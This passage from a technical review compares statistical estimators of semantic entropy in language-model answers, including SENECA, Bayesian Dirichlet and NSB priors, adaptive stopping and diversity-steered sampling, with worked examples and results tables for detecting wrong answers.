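Real overshoots also occur. Gemma-3-12B was the only model for which the hybrid estimate exceeded the reference on average, and only on POTATO. The three questions mentioned earlier caused this, because an extremely rare second meaning appeared among the first ten answers to each. Nine answers with the common meaning and one with the rare meaning give a hybrid estimate of at least 0.53, while the reference for each question was below 0.05. Without the most extreme of the three, which had a reference below 0.005, the hybrid estimate was below the reference on average, as usual.

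Any correction based on singletons runs this risk, because the counts do not show whether an answer seen once is the only rare meaning or one of many. Grouping errors add to the risk. If the entailment model wrongly separates one paraphrase from the rest, it creates a false singleton, and the correction amplifies the mistake.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose SHADE, a variation on the hybrid. It estimates the missing mass from both singletons and meanings that appear twice, which gives 0.26 for the Olympics question, and blends the resulting count of meanings with a different graph-based count. The blend is a weighted average when estimated coverage is high and close to the larger of the two counts when it is low. The published equation then adds (k − 1)/(2N) to the count before it enters the Chao-Shen formula, although the text describes this adjustment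 as a subtraction. The experiments used four models and five question-answering datasets, with the number of meanings in 100 answers as the reference. With five answers, SHADE's count was off by 2.86 meanings on average, compared with 3.52 for the hybrid and 4.18 for the number observed. With ten, the figures were 3.01, 3.06 and 3.65, leaving SHADE a lead of only 0.05 over the hybrid. The paper does not report errors in the entropy itself. At five answers, where SHADE did best, its formula also gives a lower missing mass when all five answers differ (0.33) than when the counts are 2, 2 and 1 (0.60), even though five different answers would suggest more unseen meanings.

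### SENECA's self-consistent missing mass

McCabe and Huang's SENECA keeps the Chao-Shen formula but replaces the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass with one that uses all the counts and a guess at how many meanings remain unseen.

The starting point is the expression given earlier for the expected missing mass, Σ p(1 − p)^N. The sum covers all possible meanings, so it has one part for meanings in the sample and another for those outside it. If the missing mass were m, a reasonable probability for an observed meaning would be its observed share p̂_i shrunk to (1 − m)p̂_i. If v meanings were unseen and equally likely, each would have probability m/v. Substituting these values gives

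μ(m) = Σ (1 − m)p̂_i (1 − (1 − m)p̂_i)^N + m(1 − m/v)^N

where the sum covers the observed meanings. The function μ turns an assumed missing mass into the missing mass one would then expect. SENECA looks for the value at which the two agree:

μ(m) = m

For the Olympics question, suppose two cities are unseen. Assuming a missing mass of 0.10 gives an expected value above 0.10, and assuming 0.30 gives one below 0.30. The assumed and expected values agree at about 0.20, compared with the Good-Turing estimate of 0.30. McCabe and Huang prove that a solution always exists, and that it is unique if v stays within certain limits. For ten answers, the method keeps v between 1 and 32.4.

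The entropy estimate is the Chao-Shen formula with p̃_i = (1 − m)p̂_i:

Ĥ_SENECA = −Σ p̃_i log p̃_i / (1 − (1 − p̃_i)^N)

With m at 0.20, the Olympics estimate is 1.80, almost the same as Chao-Shen's 1.81.

The method needs a value for v, which is as hard to estimate as K. In the example, the missing mass is 0.16 if one city is unseen and 0.30 if five are, but the entropy estimate only rises from 1.79 to 1.81. Similarly, when McCabe and Huang replaced their default method of estimating K with any of three others in simulations, the accuracy of the entropy estimates stayed roughly the same.

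SENECA differs more from Chao-Shen in the special cases. When all ten answers differ, the self-consistent missing mass stays below one, so the entropy formula works without a convention. With v at its upper limit, the missing mass is 0.79 and the estimate is 4.23 nats. When there are no singletons but more than one meaning, SENECA's missing mass is still above zero. Counts of 8 and 2 give a missing mass of about 0.05 with one unseen meaning, and an estimate of 0.57 nats instead of Chao-Shen's 0.54. When all the answers agree, however, the solution is m = 0, so SENECA doesn't correct false zeros.

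### Errors in simulations

McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 artificial distributions with known entropy. The distributions came from eight families, each in nine sizes ranging from 2 to 50 possible outcomes. In some families, all outcomes were equally or almost equally likely, while others had a few common outcomes and many rare ones. For each distribution, they simulated 1,000 samples of ten draws each.

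They reported results separately for distributions with at most ten outcomes and for those with more than ten, where a sample of ten must miss some outcomes. The table shows the range of average root mean squared errors across the eight families for five of the estimators.

| Estimator | At most ten outcomes | More than ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| James-Stein | 0.26–0.32 | 0.67–1.35 |
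| Grassberger | 0.25–0.35 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

With more than ten outcomes, SENECA had the lowest average error in every family. With ten or fewer, the corrected estimators had similar errors. James-Stein shrinkage did best in several of the uneven families, and SENECA's error was at most 11% above the lowest. But James-Stein did poorly with more than ten outcomes, and users rarely know in advance whether there are more than ten.

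SENECA's advantage comes from a compromise between bias and variance. With more than ten outcomes, it fell between the discrete estimator, which had a large bias and little scatter, and Chao-Shen, which had a small bias and large scatter. This is partly because SENECA estimates the missing mass more steadily. With more than ten outcomes, the average root mean squared error of that estimate was 0.19 to 0.24 for Good-Turing, depending on the family, and 0.16 to 0.17 for SENECA. With ten or fewer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.14 to 0.18 for Good-Turing and 0.14 to 0.17 for SENECA.

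SENECA's advantage over other estimators depends on the shape of the distribution. For equally likely outcomes in the larger sizes, its average error was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao-Shen. For the most uneven family, in which the probability of the outcome ranked r is proportional to 1/r^1.5, SENECA and Grassberger both had an error of 0.56, and Chao-Shen had 0.57. When a language model gives one answer most of the time and a range of others rarely, its distribution is closer to this family than to equally likely outcomes, so the largest gains in the simulation may not carry over to such questions.

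Doubling the sample to twenty draws, with distributions of up to 100 outcomes, gave similar results. SENECA's average error for distributions with more than twenty outcomes was 0.43 to 0.52. Chao-Shen's error fell to between 0.43 and 0.65, and was slightly lower than SENECA's in the two most uneven families.

Artificial distributions may favour the assumptions of whoever chooses them, so McCabe and Huang also used 58 collections of insects from a 1973 survey of tropical sites. They treated each collection as a complete population, drew samples of 10 to 50 insects and estimated the entropy of the species distribution. SENECA ranked highest overall, followed by Chao-Shen and a later estimator by Chao and colleagues. The overall ranking used points based on each estimator's rank for every collection and sample size, so it shows how consistently SENECA did well but not how much better its estimates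 were.

Neither test included the hybrid estimator, because its graph-based count needs text. McCabe and Huang did include both methods in an experiment on language models, but they measured only how well the scores detect wrong answers, which a later section covers. It is therefore still unclear which method more accurately estimates the semantic entropy of a real model's answers.

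## Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every distribution over meanings that the model might have. It raises the probability of the distributions that fit the sample, then averages the entropies of all the distributions, weighted by their updated probabilities. This gives a standard deviation as well as an estimate, whereas the estimators described so far give only one number. The estimate can be above zero even when all the answers have the same meaning. However, the user has to choose the prior before seeing any answers, and with ten answers that choice can affect the estimate more than the data does.

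### A belief about the probabilities

Assume for now that the number of possible meanings, K, is known. The usual starting belief, or prior, is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of K probabilities that add up to one. Its symmetric form has a single setting, the prior weight α, and gives a list p_1, …, p_K a density proportional to

p_1^(α−1) × p_2^(α−1) × … × p_K^(α−1)

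If α is 1, the exponents are zero, so all lists are equally likely. A smaller α favours lists in which a few meanings have nearly all the probability, and a larger α favours lists that spread the probability evenly.

The Dirichlet distribution is popular because it is easy to update. If meaning i appears n_i times in the sample, the probability of the sample is proportional to the product of the terms p_i^(n_i). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, so the exponents add up. The updated belief, or posterior, is another Dirichlet distribution with parameters

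a_i = n_i + α

The prior weight therefore acts like α imaginary answers added to every possible meaning, including those that never appeared. The parameters sum to A = N + Kα, and the posterior mean probability of meaning i is a_i/A. In the Olympics example, with five possible cities and α = 1, the posterior mean for St. Louis is 6/15 = 0.40, down from an observed share of 0.50.

### The posterior mean entropy

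In *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples*, Wolpert and Wolf derived the average entropy under this posterior for a prior weight of 1. The formula for any prior weight follows from two facts about the Dirichlet distribution.

The average of log p_i is ψ(a_i) − ψ(A). Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and the result comes from differentiating the logarithm of the distribution's normalising constant. Also, multiplying the density by p_i gives a_i/A times another Dirichlet density, in which a_i is larger by one. Together these give

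E[p_i log p_i] = (a_i/A) × (ψ(a_i + 1) − ψ(A + 1))

Adding up the terms and reversing the sign gives the posterior mean entropy:

Ĥ = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (a_i/A) ψ(a_i + 1), summed over all K possible meanings

For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant. The constant cancels, so with a weight of 1 the formula needs only fractions. For the Olympics question with K = 5, the parameters are 6, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and A is 15. The first term is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15 = 3.32. The weighted average of the corresponding sums for the five cities is 1.95, so the estimate is 1.37 nats, almost the same as the discrete estimate of 1.36.

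A common shortcut is to compute the entropy of the average probabilities instead. Wolpert and Wolf point out that this is a different quantity. It is 1.49 in the example, and it is always at least as high as the posterior mean of the entropy because entropy is concave.

Wolpert and Wolf also prove that the posterior mean has the lowest possible mean squared error, averaged over distributions drawn from the prior. This does not ensure low error for distributions that are unlikely under the prior, and they tell readers to choose the prior with care.

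This result casts doubt on one of the comparisons described earlier. Arora and colleagues drew their simulated distributions from a Dirichlet distribution with weight 1, so the Wolpert-Wolf estimator with that weight and the correct K should have had the lowest error for every K. With ten draws, the estimator they tested had the lowest error only for K = 2, so it must have used a different weight or K. Its higher error for other values of K is therefore not evidence against the method itself.

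### Not knowing how many meanings are possible

If ten cities are possible, the five unseen ones each receive one imaginary answer, and the Olympics estimate rises from 1.37 to 1.89. A user who considers five and ten cities equally plausible can average the two estimates to get 1.63.

The posterior standard deviation also grows, from 0.13 nats if K is 5 to 0.15 if K is 10. The total variance is the average of the two variances, 0.020, plus the variance between the two estimates, 0.067. The combined standard deviation is therefore 0.29 nats, and more than three quarters of the variance comes from not knowing K.

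Equal weights ignore the sample's evidence about K. Under a prior weight of 1, counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 are 2.7 times as probable with ten possible meanings as with five. Bayes' rule would therefore change the weights to 0.27 for five meanings and 0.73 for ten, giving an estimate of 1.75.

### How the prior weight drives the estimate

Hausser and Strimmer list the usual prior weights and note that statisticians do not agree on which is best. The next table shows the posterior mean entropy, in nats, that four of these weights give for samples of ten answers.

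| Prior weight per meaning | Name of the prior | No data, K = 10 | Olympics, K = 5 | Olympics, K = 10 | Ten unanimous answers, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/K | Perks | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| √N/K | Minimax | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| 1 | Bayes-Laplace | 1.93 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 1.49 |

The last column shows that these estimators do not produce false zeros but can overcorrect badly. With K = 10 and a weight of 1, the estimate is 1.49 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.10 if all ten differ. Every sample of ten gives an estimate in this range, although the true entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 2.30.

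A prior over the probabilities of meanings is also a prior over entropy. A prior with a weight of 1 on each meaning treats all lists of probabilities alike, but it favors high entropy because few of those lists are very uneven. With ten possible meanings, the prior mean entropy is 1.93 out of a possible 2.30, with a standard deviation of only 0.15. With fifty, the mean is 3.50 out of 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

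Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that fixing the prior's weight nearly fixes the entropy. With many possible outcomes, the standard deviation of the entropy under the prior never exceeds about 0.42 nats for any weight, while the range of possible entropies grows with the number of outcomes. The posterior can therefore be confident and wrong until the sample is large. *Inference of entropies of discrete random variables with unknown cardinalities* adds a rule of thumb that the data hardly affect the estimate if the weight is much larger than N/K, the number of samples divided by the number of possible outcomes.

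The prior helps when it is right. In the earlier model with one meaning at probability 0.9 and another at 0.1, correctly setting K to 2 with a weight of 1 gives a root mean squared error of 0.13 nats from ten answers, compared with 0.22 for counting. If K is set to 10 instead, every possible estimate is at least 1.49 nats, although the true entropy is 0.33.

Hausser and Strimmer found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 categories, using the entropy of the average probabilities. Weights of 1/2 and 1 did very well when the true distributions came from a Dirichlet distribution with weight 1. They did less well on a power law, and failed completely when a few categories held nearly all the probability. Weights of 1/K and √N/K were usually only slightly better than counting. Language models often concentrate their probability on one or two answers, similar to the case where the larger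 weights failed.

James-Stein shrinkage, described earlier, is equivalent to choosing the prior weight from the data and computing the entropy of the average probabilities. For the Olympics question with K = 10, this weight is about 0.52 per meaning.

*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves that Dirichlet priors do not improve on counting when the number of possible outcomes is large, whether one uses the posterior mean entropy or the entropy of the average probabilities.

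### Priors that are nearly flat in entropy

Nemenman and colleagues' solution is to average over prior weights instead of fixing one. Before any data, the expected entropy for a given weight is

ξ(α) = ψ(Kα + 1) − ψ(α + 1)

The expected entropy ξ rises from 0 to log K as α goes from zero to infinity. The prior on α makes every value of ξ equally likely. Since each α implies an entropy close to its ξ, the mixture gives a roughly flat prior on entropy, which gets closer to flat as K grows.

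After the sample arrives, Bayes' rule gives more influence to the weights under which the observed counts were more probable. The NSB estimate is the resulting weighted average of the fixed-weight estimates, which a computer can find by integrating over α. (The formula that Arora and colleagues print leaves out the adjustment for the observed counts. It would give 1.53 instead of 1.71 for the Olympics question with K = 10, but their experiments used an existing implementation.)

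For the Olympics question, the NSB estimate is about 1.43 if K is 5 and 1.71 if K is 10. This gap of 0.28 is roughly half the gap for a fixed weight of 1, so the NSB estimate depends less on K. The two methods differ more when all ten answers agree. Such a sample is much more probable under small weights than under large ones, so the NSB estimate with K = 10 is about 0.12, compared with 1.49 for a fixed weight of 1.

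In simulations with 1,000 possible outcomes, Nemenman and colleagues found relative errors of about 10% with as few as 30 draws. This is possible because the method relies mainly on how often outcomes repeat, which gives information about the entropy long before the individual probabilities can be estimated. But they acknowledge that the prior is not flat at very small weights, where it puts extra probability on an entropy of zero. They ignored this because small weights never dominated the results in their simulations. They left open whether that would hold for real data, and it does not hold when a language model's answers are unanimous.

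NSB still needs a value for K. Archer, Park and Pillow remove that requirement in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) by using the Pitman-Yor process, a prior over distributions with infinitely many outcomes. One of its two parameters controls how much probability the rare outcomes share. Fixing the parameters again implies a narrow belief about entropy, so the method averages over their values in a way that makes the belief roughly flat. Archer, Park and Pillow caution that a prior that is flat in entropy is still not objective.

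### Adding sequence probabilities

All the Bayesian methods above use only counts. Ciosek and colleagues built a three-stage estimator for language models. It also uses sequence probabilities, and it learns a prior on the number of meanings from previous questions.

The first stage sets the prior on K, the number of meanings a prompt can produce. The researchers generated 100 answers to each of 200 prompts from the dataset and counted the meanings for each prompt. The relative frequencies of these counts serve as the prior for new questions. This requires no labels for right and wrong answers, but it requires 20,000 generated answers for each combination of model and dataset, enough for 2,000 questions at ten answers each. The counts may also be too low, since even 100 answers can miss rare meanings.

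For a new question, the method rules out any K below the number of meanings seen and rescales the remaining frequencies. (One printed formula also rules out K equal to that number, but the pseudocode allows it.) The method does not otherwise use the counts to update the probabilities for K, so it skips the step that moved the Olympics estimate from 1.63 to 1.75.

The second stage constrains the Dirichlet posterior for each remaining K. A meaning's probability must be at least the total probability of its distinct sampled strings. The method discards every distribution that gives any meaning less than this minimum and rescales the rest of the posterior. For St. Louis, the minimum is 0.32.

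Length-normalised values would not work here, because minimums that add up to more than one rule out every distribution.

The third stage computes the average entropy under the constrained posterior, for which the digamma formula no longer holds. Ciosek and colleagues approximate it by self-normalised importance sampling. They draw many distributions uniformly from those that satisfy the constraint, compute the entropy of each, and take a weighted average:

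Ĥ = Σ w_j H(b_j) / Σ w_j

Here b_j is the j-th distribution drawn, H(b_j) is its entropy, and w_j is its density under the original Dirichlet posterior. The estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so it can be computed without knowing how much of the posterior the constraint discarded. This division introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of draws grows.

Two possible draws for the Olympics question show how the weights work, again with K = 5 and a prior weight of 1. One gives all 0.49 of the leftover probability to St. Louis and has an entropy of 0.69. The other divides it equally among the five cities and has an entropy of 1.47. The second draw fits the observed counts better, so its weight is about 25 times as large.

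Finally, the method averages the results over the possible values of K. These steps require no further answers from the model. In the experiments, generating the answers took over a week on one A100 GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU.

### When the constraint matters

For the ten Olympics answers, the constraint raises the estimate only slightly, from 1.37 to 1.38 with K = 5 and a weight of 1. The minimum for St. Louis excludes some high-entropy distributions, while the minimums for the other cities exclude some low-entropy ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

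The constraint matters much more when one string has a high probability. Suppose all ten answers are the same string, with probability 0.98. With K = 10 meanings and a weight of 1, the counts alone give an implausible estimate of 1.49. The constraint leaves a probability of only 0.02 for the other nine meanings, so the estimate can be at most 0.14. Ciosek and colleagues call the conditioning "key to obtaining good empirical results".

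It also explains why a single answer can be informative. The next table shows estimates from one answer, assuming exactly two possible meanings and a prior weight of 1.

| Probability of the one sampled string | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |

Counting and rescaled likelihood weighting give zero in all four cases. An improbable string barely constrains the distribution, so the Bayesian estimate stays close to its unconstrained value of 0.50.

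With one answer, though, the estimate depends only on that string's probability, since the count is always one and the prior is the same for every question in the dataset. In the table, the estimate falls as the probability rises. If this holds in general, ranking questions by the estimate is the same as ranking them by how improbable the string is, which requires no Bayesian calculation.

Long answers weaken the method for the same reason. They make the minimums close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior and the counts.

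### Results with a fixed number of answers

The experiments covered three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, on TriviaQA, SQuAD, SVAMP and Natural Questions. For each combination, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1. They used 200 prompts for the prior on K and the other 800 for testing. They generated the answer to be checked in a separate run at temperature 0.1 and labeled it by its word overlap with the reference answer (F1 score, threshold 0.5).

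The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Counting is missing from the one-answer column because it always scores 0.500 there.

| Model | Dataset | Bayesian, 1 answer | Bayesian, 2 answers | Counting, 2 answers | Bayesian, 5 answers | Counting, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 0.669 | 0.723 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.730 |
| | SVAMP | 0.796 | 0.855 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.849 |
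| | SQuAD | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.670 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 | Natural Questions | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.732 |
| | SVAMP | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| | SQuAD | 0.617 | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.647 | 0.780 | 0.762 |
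| | SVAMP | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| | SQuAD | 0.628 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.688 |

The Bayesian estimator beats counting in every row, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the advantage is 0.071 with two answers and 0.016 with five. With five answers, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap in half of the combinations. Those intervals come from resampling the answers, not the questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from testing only 800 questions. With six or more answers, counting is sometimes slightly ahead, as it is for Mistral on TriviaQA.

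Access to sequence probabilities does not fully explain the Bayesian method's gain over counting. Rescaled likelihood weighting without length normalisation uses the same probabilities, but with two answers it averages 0.696, compared with 0.749 for the Bayesian method and 0.677 for counting. With five answers it averages 0.745, below counting at 0.765. Rescaling discards the total probability of the sampled strings, which the Bayesian constraint keeps.

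Two simpler baselines sometimes outperform the Bayesian estimator, mainly with Mistral. They are the log-probability of a single low-temperature answer and P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true. With one sampled answer from Mistral, the Bayesian estimator scores 0.635 on Natural Questions, while P(True) scores 0.731. On SQuAD, the Bayesian estimator scores 0.628 and the log-probability baseline scores 0.698. Ciosek and colleagues report that their adaptive version, which draws more answers for harder questions, needs at least three answers on average to outperform both baselines with Mistral. P(True) is much less reliable on the Llama models, scoring below 0.5 on all four datasets with Llama 2.

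For Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimator scores 0.731 with one answer, while the log-probability baseline scores 0.614. This gap is puzzling because both methods depend on the probability of just one string. One difference is that the Bayesian estimator uses a random draw at temperature 1, while the baseline uses a low-temperature answer. The negative log-probability of the random draw equals the entropy over strings on average, whereas that of the low-temperature answer mainly reflects the probability of the model's most likely wording. The paper does not test whether this difference explains the gap.

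### Sensitivity to the prior weight

Ciosek and colleagues used a prior weight of 0.5 throughout. They also tried 0.1 and 1 with Llama 2 on TriviaQA, and found that the choice had little effect on performance.

In the earlier table, changing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised the estimate for ten unanimous answers from 0.31 to 1.49. The AUROC can still stay nearly unchanged, because a larger weight can raise all the estimates without changing their order much. The constraint also reduces the influence of the prior when the sampled strings are probable. The test therefore supports using the estimator to rank questions, at least for one model and dataset, but does not show that the values in nats are accurate.

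None of the experiments compares the estimates with a reference entropy, though 100 answers per prompt were available to compute one. The paper's abstract claims much better estimates of semantic entropy, but the experiments show only that the estimates are better at detecting wrong answers.

### Without token probabilities

A user with black-box access can still learn a prior on K from earlier questions, apply the Dirichlet formula to the counts and compute a posterior standard deviation. However, the user can't apply the constraint, so the method loses its advantage over counting for very small samples.

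With one answer per question, every question gets the same estimate, so AUROC is 0.5. With two, the answers either agree or differ. Counting and the count-only Bayesian estimator both give the higher score when the answers differ, so the two methods rank questions identically.

For up to five answers, the discrete and Dirichlet estimates also rank the possible counts in the same order, for any fixed prior weight. With five answers, the order from most concentrated to most spread out is: 5; 4 and 1; 3 and 2; 3, 1 and 1; 2, 2 and 1; 2, 1, 1 and 1; and five singletons. Both estimates rise at each step, the Dirichlet estimate because more even counts and a larger K both raise it. The whole advantage over counting in the table of results must therefore come from the sequence probabilities.

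With six answers, the counts alone no longer determine how samples rank by uncertainty. For example, counts of 3 and 3 are more even than counts of 4, 1 and 1 but include fewer meanings, so two estimators can rank these samples differently. Ciosek and colleagues do not report results for a count-only version, so their experiments do not show whether the Bayesian estimator would do better when the rankings differ.

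## Deciding how many answers to draw, and which

Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question in their main experiments, but they suggest on their research group's website that about five, or even fewer, may be enough. Any fixed number is too many for some questions and too few for others. A Bayesian estimator can set the number separately for each question, because its posterior variance measures how uncertain the estimate still is. Other methods change which answers the model produces, so a small sample contains more meanings.

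### Stopping when the variance is low

Ciosek and colleagues draw one answer at a time. After each answer they update the posterior and compute the variance of the entropy h, including the part that comes from not knowing the number of possible meanings, K:

Var(h) = E_K[Var(h | K)] + Var_K(E[h | K])

The method keeps drawing while Var(h) is above a chosen threshold γ and stops once it is at or below γ. A higher threshold means fewer answers and less precise estimates. (One version of the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, in both the formula and the pseudocode, but its explanation of γ fits the rule given here.)

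Suppose γ is 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. As before, the prior weight is 1, and the number of possible meanings is equally likely to be five or ten. An easy question asks for the capital of France, and the model's first answer is "Paris", with a sequence probability of 0.97. All other strings share the remaining 0.03, so the entropy must be low. The estimate is about 0.16 and its variance is below 0.001, so the method stops after one answer.

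The Olympics question takes longer. The next table assumes that "Athens" comes last among the ten answers. It leaves out the minimums set by the sequence probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answers drawn | Counts per city | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 1 | 1.60 | 0.116 |
| 9 | 5, 2, 1, 1 | 1.58 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.63 | 0.086 |

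The variance first falls below 0.09 at the tenth answer.

The variance does not always fall as answers accumulate. Suppose ten answers have the same meaning, but each is a long sentence with a negligible sequence probability. Under the same prior, the variance is 0.16, higher than at the start. The estimate is 0.84 if there are five possible meanings and 1.49 if there are ten, and the answers give little information about how much probability the rare meanings share. The rule would keep drawing answers to a question that the model may always answer the same way. Ciosek and colleagues used a smaller prior weight and learned their prior on K from data, so their numbers would differ. But the example shows that stopping early on easy questions depends heavily on the sampled strings having high probability.

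The rule is also designed to estimate entropy more precisely than error detection requires. If a user flags every question with an entropy above 0.7, it is already fairly clear after five answers that the Olympics question should be flagged, because its estimate is 1.60 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Five more answers make the estimate more precise but are unlikely to change the decision.

### The reported saving

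Ciosek and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted AUROC against the average number of answers per question. Their adaptive estimator had a higher AUROC than the other semantic entropy estimators at nearly every average. The journal abstract reports that it needs 53% of the samples used by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. An earlier version of the paper reports 59%.

Neither figure measures the benefit of adaptive stopping alone. The estimators used for comparison draw a fixed number of answers and also lack the Bayesian constraint, which helps even when the number of answers is fixed at two.

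The saving also excludes the 20,000 answers used to learn the prior on K. If the method saves 47% of a ten-answer budget, or 4.7 answers per question, it makes up for those 20,000 after about 4,300 questions. With the earlier figure, it takes about 4,900.

### Reweighting answers from an altered distribution

Random sampling wastes answers by repeating common meanings. A sampler that favours new meanings wastes fewer, but the counts then no longer reflect how often the model would give each answer. Importance sampling corrects for this. If p(s) is the probability of string s under the original model and q(s) is its probability under the altered sampler, each answer gets the weight

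w(s) = p(s)/q(s)

The estimated probability of a meaning is the total weight of its answers divided by N:

p̂(m) = (1/N) Σ w(s_i), summed over the sampled answers with meaning m

This is correct on average because a string that the sampler draws five times too often gets a fifth of the weight each time. The sampler must give some probability to every string the model can produce, because weighting can't correct for strings that are never drawn. In practice, researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, as in the self-normalised sampling described earlier.

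The earlier model has two meanings, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, each with a single wording, and its true entropy is 0.33. An altered sampler draws each with probability 0.5, so an answer A has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and an answer B has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If ten draws give five of each, counting them equally gives an entropy of 0.69, far too high. Weighting them gives totals of 9 for A and 1 for B, which yield the correct probabilities and an entropy of 0.33.

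The altered sampler is also much less likely to produce a false zero. Ten altered draws miss one of the two meanings only 0.2% of the time, compared with 35% for ten ordinary draws.

A badly chosen sampler makes the estimate worse. If it draws A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, each A has weight 9 and each B has weight 0.11. A typical sample of ten contains one A and nine Bs, and the A supplies 90% of the total weight. The estimate is zero if the sample contains no A, which happens 35% of the time, and 0.19 if it contains two.

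The effective sample size measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective size equals N when all the weights are the same. The typical sample from the bad sampler has an effective size of 1.2 out of ten, while the even split from the good one has 6.1. The measure ignores the benefit of finding rare meanings, so a low value suggests high variance but isn't enough to judge the sampler.

### Swapping one word

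Semantically diverse language generation (SDLG) edits an answer to search for one with a different meaning. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The paper later appeared as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*.

The method starts with one complete answer and scores every possible replacement of one token by another. The score is the average of three parts:

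- how much the original token contributes to the answer's meaning;
- how strongly the replacement pushes the meaning towards a contradiction;
- how probable the language model considers the replacement at that point.

The first two parts come from the entailment model that also groups the answers. The method makes the highest-scoring replacement, discards everything after it and lets the language model finish the sentence. It then returns to the original answer and uses the next replacement on the list.

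Aichberger and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "Albert Einstein did" to a question about who proposed the theory of relativity. The method replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer". An uncertain model may then credit Albert Schweitzer, which adds a new meaning, while a model with little uncertainty may write that Schweitzer didn't but Einstein did, which keeps the original meaning.

The weight of an edited answer is the probability of the token the method forced. If the model would have chosen "Schweitzer" 2% of the time at that point, the answer's weight is 0.02. The derivation assumes that the method would have edited the same position however the original sentence ended. Aichberger and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" that needs further study. In their experiments, the first answer also came from beam search rather than a random draw, so the weights are approximate.

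The experiments used Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and ten answers per question. The table shows AUROC averaged over four model sizes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Dataset | 2023 formula, random draws | Corrected formula, random draws | Corrected formula, SDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.452 | 0.847 | 0.921 |
| CoQA | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
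| TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

The new sampling method, SDLG, helped a lot only on TruthfulQA. On all three datasets, replacing the 2023 formula helped more than changing the sampler. On CoQA, SDLG found 74% more meanings in ten answers than random sampling did, but the AUROC did not improve. Aichberger and colleagues got better results by leaving the probabilities inside the logarithm unnormalised, so their "corrected" score is not quite an entropy.

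SDLG saves computation by reusing the part of the answer before the replacement. This cut arithmetic operations by at least 15% on TruthfulQA, 21% on TriviaQA and 33% on CoQA.

### Penalising repetition

SDLG compares each replacement only with the first answer, so two edited answers can still repeat each other. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, compare each new answer with all the earlier ones while the model is writing it. Before each token, they lower the log-probability of every candidate t:

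log q(t) = log p(t) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer) + constant

The similarity is the average entailment probability in the two directions, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. The penalty strength λ starts at zero and rises as the new answer becomes more like an earlier one. With λ = 1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 loses more than half its probability relative to one with a similarity of 0.1. Because ordinary entailment models expect complete sentences, Park and Cho retrained a small part of one to handle unfinished text.

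Park and Cho asked Llama 3 8B for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. Eight ordinary answers contained two methods, one based on pulsating stars and the other on supernovae. Eight steered answers contained seven meanings. One was a valid new method based on the cosmic microwave background, but four were nonsense. Counting every answer equally would raise the entropy estimate from 0.56 to 1.91. The importance weights should remove most of this increase, since the original model assigns the nonsense very little probability.

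The effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number of answers, or 6.4 out of 16. Park and Cho also describe a control variate, a correction term meant to reduce the variance further. As printed, it has no effect, because the formula subtracts a weighted average from each value and then takes the same weighted average of the results, which is always zero.

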